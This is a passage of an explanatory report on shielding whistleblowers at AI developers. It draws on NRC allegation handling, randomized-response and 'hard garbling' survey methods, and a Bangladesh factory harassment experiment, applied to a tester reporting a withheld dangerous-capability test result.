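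According to the NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016), only staff who need a reporter's name to evaluate the concern should know it. Inspectors learn which allegations are open at their plant so they can watch for related problems, but they don't learn who made them. They write up their findings without mentioning that anyone complained, and they need a senior official's approval before telling the plant's operator that an inspection is related to an allegation. The NRC keeps the current manual on its internal network, and some details may have changed since 2016.

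The current directive, the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), lists eight circumstances in which the agency may reveal a reporter's name to outsiders, including the reporter's consent, a court order and an urgent danger. Two others matter more to someone in the tester's position. The NRC may name a reporter to further an investigation into wrongdoing, and it leaves that decision to its investigators. It also tells the employer the name of anyone who complains of retaliation, because it could not investigate otherwise. The tester says that a manager withheld a result, which would probably count as wrongdoing, so these rules would protect her less than someone who reports a faulty pump.

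A reporter who is afraid to give details can ask for a signed confidentiality agreement, though the NRC doesn't grant these routinely. If she refuses both the agreement and the details, staff may consider a subpoena, provided they know how to contact her. An anonymous reporter avoids that risk, and she can agree on a code word with staff so they recognize her if she calls again.

### The letter to the plant operator

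The NRC often asks the operator to look into an allegation. Its directive tells staff to do so "whenever possible and appropriate" and always when there is an urgent danger, because the operator is responsible for safety and has the people, equipment and records at hand.

In the NRC's sample letter, staff tell the operator that they "recently received information concerning activities" at the plant. They describe the concern in an enclosure, with enough detail for a proper investigation but without the reporter's exact wording, and they normally don't forward anything the reporter wrote. They ask for a written answer within 30 days and ask whether the investigator was independent of the department concerned. The operator also has to explain how it chose the people it interviewed and the documents it sampled. Staff then check parts of the answer themselves, for example by confirming that the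 documents it cites exist.

The letter carries an allegation number, so the operator knows that somebody complained. Staff may add questions that go beyond the complaint. The NRC allows this so that staff can examine the problem thoroughly, but the extra questions could also hide the source.

Sometimes the operator guesses who complained and asks whether it may speak to that person. Staff reply that they can neither confirm nor deny that any particular person contacted them, and that the operator may talk to anyone it needs to. If the operator wants more detail than staff can safely give, they say they have reviewed the file and have nothing to add. These answers protect the reporter only if staff also give them when the guess is wrong.

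The NRC generally doesn't write to the operator if it can't include enough detail without exposing the reporter, unless she accepts the risk. It also avoids writing if the letter could compromise an investigation, or if the complaint concerns senior managers or whoever would receive the letter. Staff can then inspect the plant themselves. An auditor with the tester's report should also inspect directly instead of writing to the developer, because the release manager would probably help draft the answer and learn which records to worry about.

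Before sending a letter, NRC staff try to tell the reporter about it and usually wait 10 to 14 days for a reply. They can send the letter despite an objection after weighing the risks, whereas a reporter to CHIRP, the British aviation system, can stop her concern from going to an outside body.

After a panel discussion in February 2009, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog group, urged the NRC to refer as few allegations as possible to operators. The policy at the time was to refer as many as possible. POGO argued that a company has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own management, and that the NRC can compel people to testify and hand over documents. It also pointed out that the NRC could largely avoid the risk of exposing reporters by investigating most allegations itself, though this would require more staff. The current policy is worded more mildly than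 the 2009 one but still favours asking the operator.

### Vague allegations

The NRC does not let its staff reject an allegation because it is vague. They record it in case someone provides more detail later. If a review board decides that the staff can't pursue it, the staff close the case and write to the reporter to say what further detail they would need. They can also tell her that they have alerted inspectors to her general concern, so that the inspectors watch that area during routine inspections. If they can't contact her, they note in the file what detail they would need.

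The same letter would help someone who has deliberately generalized her report. She would learn which detail would reopen the case and, before deciding whether to provide it, could estimate how many people knew it.

### Several people with the same concern

Sometimes several people report the same thing, for example that a security guard in a parked patrol vehicle was not paying attention. The NRC may handle these reports as one case if they concern a specific technical matter and arrive within a day or two of each other. If they arrive weeks apart, staff may prefer to open a new case. Before combining reports, staff have to make sure that the concerns are the same, because merging two similar accounts can lose something that only one of them contains. They normally keep retaliation complaints separate, since the number of complaints helps them judge whether people at the plant are afraid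 to speak up.

Staff don't tell a second reporter that someone has already made an allegation about the matter, because this would reveal that there was a first reporter. If another tester reports the missing result, the auditor should likewise not mention the first report to them, unless both testers have agreed to be introduced through an escrow.

POGO said the NRC did a good job of comparing new allegations with earlier ones, but it had also heard of two problems. Staff cited their failure to prove an earlier allegation to discredit someone who made a similar one. They also told a new reporter that they had already looked into the matter, when she knew something the earlier investigation had not covered. POGO gave no numbers, so it is unclear how often this happened. It recommended checking how far a new allegation overlaps with earlier cases, without assuming the same verdict.

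A generalized report is especially easy to dismiss in this way, because leaving out details makes different events look alike. Suppose somebody reported last year that a result was missing from an earlier release file, and the auditor found nothing. In the escrow example, one such report raised the auditor's estimated probability of a missing result from 20 to 71 percent. If her search would have found a missing result only 30 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the estimate to 64 percent. The earlier report is probably still true, which is a reason to take the tester's report more seriously. If she closed the earlier case because it was too vague to check, her estimate should stay at 71 percent.

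### Requesting records for three releases

Before the auditor contacts the developer, she and the tester should agree on the general version of the report and the questions she will ask. The tester may notice, for example, that one question repeats a phrase the release manager used at the meeting. They should also agree on which further details the auditor may use if the first search fails.

The auditor then asks the developer for the results of all dangerous-capability tests for its latest three releases, along with the files that the executives used. Suppose each release had 25 test results, and she needs half an hour to trace each one from the computer log to the release file. In each release she also finds two results that are missing for an innocent reason, such as a later test that replaced them. She needs four hours to clear up each missing result, including the one that the tester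 reported.

| What the auditor requests | Her working time | People whose report could have prompted the request |
|---|---|---|
| The log of the run that crashed | 4.5 hours | 12 |
| All results and the file for the latest release | 24.5 hours | 60 |
| All results and files for the latest three releases | 65.5 hours | 120 |

The last figure assumes that thirty people work on all three releases and that each release also has thirty people who work on no other. Checking all three releases takes 41 more hours than checking one and doubles the number of people who could have prompted the request. That number falls back to sixty once the auditor asks about the missing break-in test. She can delay this by asking about all seven missing results in one letter, in the same words, but the release manager knows which of them he left out on purpose.

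Requesting extra records to hide a source is a reasonable extension of the NRC's practice, but the NRC manual doesn't describe it, and there is no track record to show how well it works.

### Using a scheduled audit

Making the request during a routine audit also keeps the developer from being sure that anyone reported anything. Suppose the auditor examines the latest three releases every quarter, and the developer thinks that one audit in ten follows up a report. If the developer suspects all sixty people equally, it would put the chance that any one of them reported the missing result at 1 in 600, compared with 1 in 60 if it were sure that somebody had. For the tester who objected in front of the release manager, the chance would fall from 50 percent to 5 percent.

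This works only if the auditor does the same thing every time. If she normally checks one release and suddenly asks for three, the developer will wonder why. The audit plan should therefore specify three releases from the start.

The NRC also uses inspections that are due anyway to look into reports. Its staff use a worksheet to decide whether to write to the operator or inspect the plant. One reason it gives for inspecting is that an ongoing or upcoming inspection can cover the matter. The worksheet doesn't mention hiding the source at this point. But the NRC also has resident inspectors assigned to particular plants, so a question about a pump need not mean that anyone complained about it. An auditor who visits an AI company four times a year has fewer chances to ask without drawing attention.

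Waiting for a quarterly audit takes as long as waiting for a quarterly batch, and it also gives the developer time to prepare. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, a reporter advised the NRC to investigate sleeping guards with a surprise inspection, but the agency decided against it. POGO thought a surprise inspection would probably have saved time and money and avoided the public distrust that followed. Sleeping guards leave no record, so an inspector has to arrive unannounced to catch them, but an auditor can read the logs of a test run months later. Advance notice therefore does less harm in the tester's case, if the developer has to keep its logs and can't change them unnoticed.

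### Interviewing everyone in a role

The auditor may also need to interview people, and her choice of people can expose the tester. If she invites only the three who attended the meeting, the release manager will know what she has heard. Interviewing all twelve testers would take about 18 hours, at an hour and a half each, including notes, but the developer may still conclude that a tester wrote the report. Interviewing all sixty people who worked on the release avoids this but takes 90 hours. If every audit includes interviews with all the testers, interviewing only those twelve is enough.

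The auditor should ask everyone the same questions in the same order, including whether they know of a test result that did not reach the people who approve releases. Somebody else may tell her about the omission. If each tester has a 20 percent chance of mentioning it when asked, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one of the reporter's eleven colleagues will. But only two of them heard what the release manager said at the meeting, and the chance that at least one of them will mention it is 36 percent. The auditor has to protect these people too, so she should attribute what she learns to "interviews" without giving a job title.

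The tester needs to know in advance whether a company lawyer will be present and whether the developer can read the notes. If either is true, she can answer briefly or decline to answer, but she shouldn't lie. A false denial on record would damage her credibility if she later agreed to testify.

### What the auditor can conclude

The auditor can establish from the records alone that the break-in test took place, that the model scored above the company's limit and that the executives' file did not include the result. These findings would be enough to require the developer to correct the file and show the result to the executives. They may also be enough to conclude that the developer broke its own safety rules.

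The records probably won't show why the result was missing. The release manager can say that he forgot it or thought a later test had replaced it. The auditor can ask for the edit history of all three files and the minutes of every meeting about them. But if the result was never in a draft, the edit history will not show a deletion, and there may be no minutes. In a similar situation, NRC staff can tell the person who made the report that they confirmed certain facts but could not confirm that anyone acted improperly.

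The auditor may also find nothing because the developer's list of tests is incomplete. She can compare the list with the computer logs, where every test should have left a trace. If she has the tester's precise version of the report, she can see that the crashed run is missing from the list, but she can't safely ask about it.

### When the tester has to choose

Once the auditor has compared the records and finished the interviews, she may have no more questions she can ask without using the tester's details. The tester must then either accept more exposure or let the case close, and what she would gain from more exposure depends on what the auditor has found.

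If the auditor has found nothing, the tester can allow her to ask about the run that crashed. This reduces the number of possible authors from sixty to twelve, but without it the missing result may never be found. If the auditor has already found the missing result but can't show that the manager left it out on purpose, only the account of the meeting will help. That account has three possible authors, and the release manager remembers which of them objected. The first risk seems easier to justify, because the whole case depends on it. In the second situation the executives will learn the result anyway, so if the tester refuses, the main loss is that the manager may not be held responsible.

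The tester has this choice only if the auditor has promised it to her. Under rules like the NRC's, the auditor could override her refusal in an emergency or to investigate wrongdoing, so she should ask about such exceptions before handing over the precise version.

If the reporter refuses and the auditor closes the case, the auditor should record what the auditor checked and found, and which detail was missing. When the NRC drops a wrongdoing case because others have priority, it tells the reporter that the decision is not a finding that her concern lacks merit. The auditor should put the same statement in the file, so that a later auditor doesn't treat the closed case as evidence against the next person who reports a missing result.

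## What deliberate vagueness gains and costs

A tester who won't let the auditor ask about the meeting weakens her case to stay hidden, and every measure described so far involves a similar trade-off. Counting the people who could have written a report shows how much protection a measure gives, but not whether it leads people to report who would otherwise have kept quiet. Researchers have studied that question with garbling, which adds random false entries to survey answers so that each answer is weaker evidence by a known amount.

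### Warner's spinner

Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), looked for a way to ask questions that people avoid or answer falsely. Suppose group A has broken a rule and group B has not. Each interviewee has a spinner that lands on A with probability p and on B otherwise. She spins it where the interviewer can't see and says "yes" if it shows her own group and "no" if it doesn't. The interviewer never learns where the spinner landed, so either answer can come from either group. Because he knows p, he can still estimate the size of group A:

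share in A = (share of "yes" answers + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.75 and 30 percent of people say "yes", the share in A is (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 10 percent. Someone who said "yes" has a 25 percent chance of belonging to A. At p = 0.5 the answers carry no information, and at p = 1 the method is the same as asking directly.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. To estimate a share of about one half with a standard error of 5 percentage points, a direct survey needs about 100 truthful people, and a spinner set to 0.75 needs about 400. But a larger direct survey doesn't correct the error caused by lying. In one of Warner's examples, 60 percent of people belong to A and a tenth of them deny it, so the direct estimate is on average 6 points too low. With 1,000 interviewees in that example, the spinner's average squared error is less than a fifth of the direct survey's when the spinner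 is set to 0.8, but 62 percent larger when it is set to 0.6. Warner assumed that everyone tells the truth once they have a spinner, and said that only experience could show whether they do.

### When an investigation reveals the informant

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) applies deliberate vagueness to the response to a report. In its model, a manager may misbehave, an employee may report him, and a superior may intervene. The manager sees only the intervention. If the superior intervenes only after a complaint, the manager knows from any intervention that the employee complained, so he can threaten to punish her if one happens. If the threat keeps her silent, he never has to carry it out. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the superior must make interventions less informative, and that a superior who responds too closely to reports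 will stop receiving them.

Their rule of thumb is to get people to complain before increasing enforcement, while keeping constant how much each intervention reveals about whether someone complained. Suppose an auditor inspects 10 percent of the teams that someone has complained about and 5 percent of the others. A manager who thought there was a 10 percent chance of a complaint will raise that estimate to 18 percent after an inspection. Once staff have begun to report, the auditor can raise the two rates to 60 and 30 percent, and the manager's estimate after an inspection will still be 18 percent.

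Ignoring 40 percent of complaints about dangerous AI models would be hard to defend. The auditor could follow up every complaint and also inspect half of the other teams, which keeps the same ratio between the two inspection rates but takes much more work. A scheduled audit of every team avoids the problem.

### Letting the system change the answers

Warner's method has a weakness in a company, because the employee controls the spinner and can ignore the result. In a common version with dice, people say "yes" if they roll a 1 or 2 and otherwise answer truthfully. Suppose 10 of 100 employees have a complaint. If everyone follows the instructions and 30 of the other 90 roll a 1 or 2, only a quarter of the "yes" answers come from people with a complaint. But employees with nothing to report may not want to say "yes" because of a die. If only 3 of the 30 do, that share rises to 77 percent, and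 the people with complaints lose most of their cover.

Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that where people fear retaliation, randomized response is no better than asking directly. They propose "hard garbling", in which the survey system itself changes a fixed share of "no" answers to "yes" and leaves every "yes" unchanged. In their laboratory experiments, hard garbling worked better than direct questions.

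If the system flips a share f of the "no" answers, the recipient can estimate how many people really said "yes":

true share = (recorded share − f) / (1 − f)

With f at 20 percent and 28 percent of answers recorded as "yes", the true share is (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 10 percent. Out of 100 people, 10 said "yes" and 90 said "no", and the system changed 18 of those 90 answers to "yes". Each of the 28 recorded "yes" answers therefore has a 10 in 28 chance, or 36 percent, of being what the person said.

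The recipient knows how common the problem is but can't act on any single answer. If she disciplined the manager of everyone recorded as "yes", she would be acting on complaints that nearly two thirds of those people never made. An employer who retaliated against all 28 would mostly punish people who hadn't complained.

### The experiment in Bangladeshi garment factories

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested hard garbling with a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh that has more than 25,000 workers. Its senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. In late 2021, a research institute at BRAC University phoned workers from two factories outside working hours and surveyed 2,245 of them. It asked workers whether, in the past year, their supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them. They answered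 "yes" or "no" for each kind of harassment, without saying which act had occurred.

Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned the workers to nine combinations of survey methods. Some workers answered directly, and for others the system changed 20 percent of "no" answers to "yes". The interviewer explained this to them and said that at least one in five answers would be recorded as "yes". Some interviewers also chatted about family and hobbies to build trust, and some left out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. The analysis covers 2,143 workers and leaves out others, mainly because one interviewer had not followed the procedure for recording answers.

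| Harassment by the supervisor | Share reporting it when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The relative increases for physical and sexual harassment are so large because few workers reported either when asked directly. In absolute terms, garbling added four or five reports per hundred workers for each kind of harassment.

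These figures come from a working paper that was still under revision for the *Review of Economic Studies* in January 2026, according to Boudreau's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). The 2023 version gave 288, 269 and 46 percent, so the estimates have barely changed, but their margins of error have widened. In slides from December 2024, the increase for physical harassment has a 95 percent range of roughly 0.7 to 8.1 points, compared with 2.0 to 6.8 in the 2023 paper, which calculated the margins differently. Garbling very probably increased reporting, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

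Boudreau and colleagues tested whether workers reported more because the explanation reassured them in general, rather than because they understood the flipping. They asked everyone a fourth sensitive question directly, about supervisors who obstructed leave requests, and workers in the garbled group were no more likely to say "yes" to it. About nine in ten had also correctly answered two questions about how the system worked.

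Leaving out the questions about team and supervisor had no clear effect on reporting. This part of the experiment is the closest to generalizing, so it is some evidence that removing details doesn't by itself persuade people to speak. The comparison is loose, because the employer had supplied the workers' phone numbers and some workers may have assumed it could identify them anyway. Leaving out those questions also made it impossible to tell how many supervisors were responsible. Building trust had no clear effect overall, though it may have increased reporting among women and reduced it among men, who were speaking to female interviewers.

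Garbling also kept interviewers from asking workers who reported harassment whether they had already complained through a company channel. Interviewers asked this of workers who answered directly, but in the garbled group the question would have revealed who had really said "yes".

An escrow that released only matching reports would have missed most of the teams where workers reported harassment or threats. Among teams with at least one worker who reported physical harassment, only an estimated 14 percent had a second. The figure was 17 percent for threats and 8 percent for sexual harassment. The survey covered only about seven workers per team, and only those willing to answer, so it may have missed other victims on some teams. Boudreau's CV lists a separate study of escrows in the same industry, still in progress.

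### A staff survey on safety pressure

An AI developer could use the same method in a regular survey, asking all 3,000 employees whether a manager had pressed them in the past three months to leave out or soften a safety result. The results could show whether the problem is growing and whether it is confined to one department. The clothing company could use its results in this way. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, the researchers told the company's managers that firing every offender would be very costly and that changing supervisors' behaviour might cost less.

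The estimate is much less precise when few people are surveyed. If 10 percent of the 3,000 would say "yes" and the system flipped each "no" independently, the random flips would give the estimate a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. With only the sixty people who worked on the release, the standard error would be about 6 points, too large to distinguish 10 percent from 5.

Choosing exactly twelve of the sixty people in advance, and recording their answers as "yes" whatever they say, cuts this error to about 2 points. But if the records show fifteen "yes" answers, the developer knows that at least three are genuine, whereas with independent flips all fifteen could be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues fixed the number of flips because they wanted precise figures for each team, but they recommend independent flips where leaks are a serious worry.

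Repeating the survey weakens the protection if anyone can link one person's answers over time. Suppose the 10 percent of employees with a complaint say "yes" every quarter. An employee recorded as "yes" once has a 36 percent chance of having said it. That chance rises to 74 percent if the employee is recorded as "yes" in two surveys, and to 99 percent in four. The survey operator should therefore not keep any record that links a person's answers from different quarters.

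Staff also have to trust the operator to follow the procedure, because they can't check whether it keeps the original answers. A survey run by the developer's own human resources department would need a lot of trust. Boudreau and colleagues think randomized response may be better for a one-time survey by an organization that respondents don't know, because respondents can see the dice themselves.

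The effect of garbling may also change as people get used to it. Managers could threaten harsher punishment, or employees could start accusing innocent managers, and either would make a change in the number of reports hard to interpret. A larger trial at several factories, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, will compare higher and lower flip rates. The AEA RCT Registry lists it as in development.

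### One hidden test result

Garbling is much less useful for the tester's problem. Suppose an auditor asks the sixty people whether they know of a result that someone left out of a release file, and only the three from the meeting answer "yes". With independent flips, she should expect about 14 recorded "yes" answers. If nobody knew of a missing result, she should expect 12, give or take 3, so she couldn't tell the two situations apart.

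If exactly twelve answers were set to "yes" in advance, a thirteenth "yes" would show that at least one person had given that answer, but that person might have misunderstood the question. In Bangladesh, 8.8 percent of the garbled group answered at least one question about the system wrongly, and those people were slightly more likely to report harassment. Even if the thirteenth "yes" were reliable, the auditor wouldn't know from it which test, release or manager was involved.

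She could add a box for details, but then the garbling would stop working. A system can turn "no" into "yes", but it can't add a believable account of a missing test without making a false accusation. The filled-in boxes would therefore show who had really said "yes".

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it hides | From whom | What the recipient loses | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
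| Generalizing | Which of the people who knew wrote the report | The developer and the public | Leads, and eventually the allegation | Few people knew the allegation itself, or managers already suspect someone |
| Delay | The date of submission | A developer that can see who contacts the recipient | Time, while the harm may continue | Nobody else contacts the recipient in the meantime |
| Batching | Which person sent which report | A developer that can see who contacts the recipient | Time until other reports arrive | The reports come from different departments, or a manager sends false ones |
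| Pooling | Which developer the report concerns | The public, other developers and sometimes the developer itself | The power to act against a named company | Only one company could have done it |
| Escrow | That a report exists, until another matches it | Everyone, including the recipient | Every report without a match | Only one person knows, or a manager makes a false deposit |
| Garbling | Whether a particular person said "yes" | Anyone who sees the recorded answers | Every individual case | The group is small, or staff don't trust the operator |

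Some of the measures work well together. The recipient can generalize a report, put it in a batch and leave out the company's name when she publishes it. Garbling is hard to combine with these measures because it produces a percentage instead of reports. It can leave dates and totals intact, unlike the editing of NASA's pilot survey, but the recipient can't be certain of any individual answer.

### Choosing a measure

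To decide whether to generalize, delay or pool a report, the reporter or recipient can ask first how urgent it is, then whether the recipient needs a pattern or a specific case, and finally how many people know the reported information.

1. Could somebody be seriously harmed before the next regular release of reports? If so, delay, batching and escrow are out of the question. The recipient needs a warning now, in the most general words that still let her prevent the harm.
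2. Does the recipient need a pattern or a case? If she wants to know how often managers press staff to change safety results, a garbled survey will tell her without anyone having to write a report. If she needs to correct a particular release file, she needs a report about that file.
3. How many people could have known the allegation, leaving aside every detail that can be dropped? If the employer would consider at least ten people and suspects none of them in particular, the reporter can generalize the text, give an outside recipient the precise version and let her act on a fixed date. With fewer than ten, rewording won't be enough. An escrow may help if colleagues know too, and pooling may help if the same thing probably happens at other companies. If only the reporter could have known, none of the six measures will hide her from her employer once the recipient raises the allegation, and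 she should speak to a lawyer first.

The minimum of ten is arbitrary, and a reporter who is already under suspicion should focus on her own risk. The procedure puts urgency first because urgency immediately rules out half of the measures.

The three questions lead to different answers for different employees. If a security engineer is the only person who has noticed that outsiders can copy one of the company's models, she should get legal advice that day and report the flaw precisely, because it is a single, urgent case. If many evaluators feel pressure to use milder wording in their reports, the developer or a regulator can use a garbled survey. The tester should send a general warning before the executives approve the release on Friday. Afterwards, sixty people could have known what she alleges, so if the model poses no immediate danger, the generalized report and a scheduled audit suit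 her best.

### The case for precise reports to a trusted recipient

It might be better to make recipients trustworthy than to make reports vague, because a recipient who knows the date, the test and the names can check the account, ask questions and correct the problem quickly. The Center for Institutional Courage's *New Research* describes a young barista who told her supervisor that a customer kept harassing her. Within days the store banned him. She didn't have to disguise anything, but this was an easy case, since the supervisor had little reason to protect a customer. The experiment in Bangladesh also gives this view some support. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that because victims are often isolated, a company needs procedures that can start with one complaint, which garbled answers don't allow.

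The main reply is that people often don't trust the recipient, and promises do little to change that. In the Bangladesh survey, an independent institute strongly assured everyone of confidentiality. Only 1.5 percent of those asked directly, without garbling or extra conversation, reported physical harassment. The rate was nearly four times as high when answers were garbled so that the records could not prove what anyone had said.

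Vagueness is worthwhile if the increase in reports outweighs the drop in how much the recipient can do with each one. If a vague report is half as likely as a precise one to lead to a correction, vagueness helps only if it more than doubles the number of reports. In the experiment, garbling more than doubled reports of physical and sexual harassment but raised reports of threats by only 45 percent. However, the garbled reports were less than half as useful as precise ones, because the company couldn't investigate any individual answer.

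The increase in reports also came from garbling, and the experiment gives little reason to expect the same from generalizing. A stronger argument for generalizing is that it protects people who would report anyway. A two-version report does this too and loses less information, because the recipient still gets the precise account. If an employee can report to an outside recipient who can refuse to tell the developer who she is, she should therefore include every detail she has. If she can only write to her employer's compliance team, the wording of the report is her main protection, and she should leave out every detail the team doesn't need.
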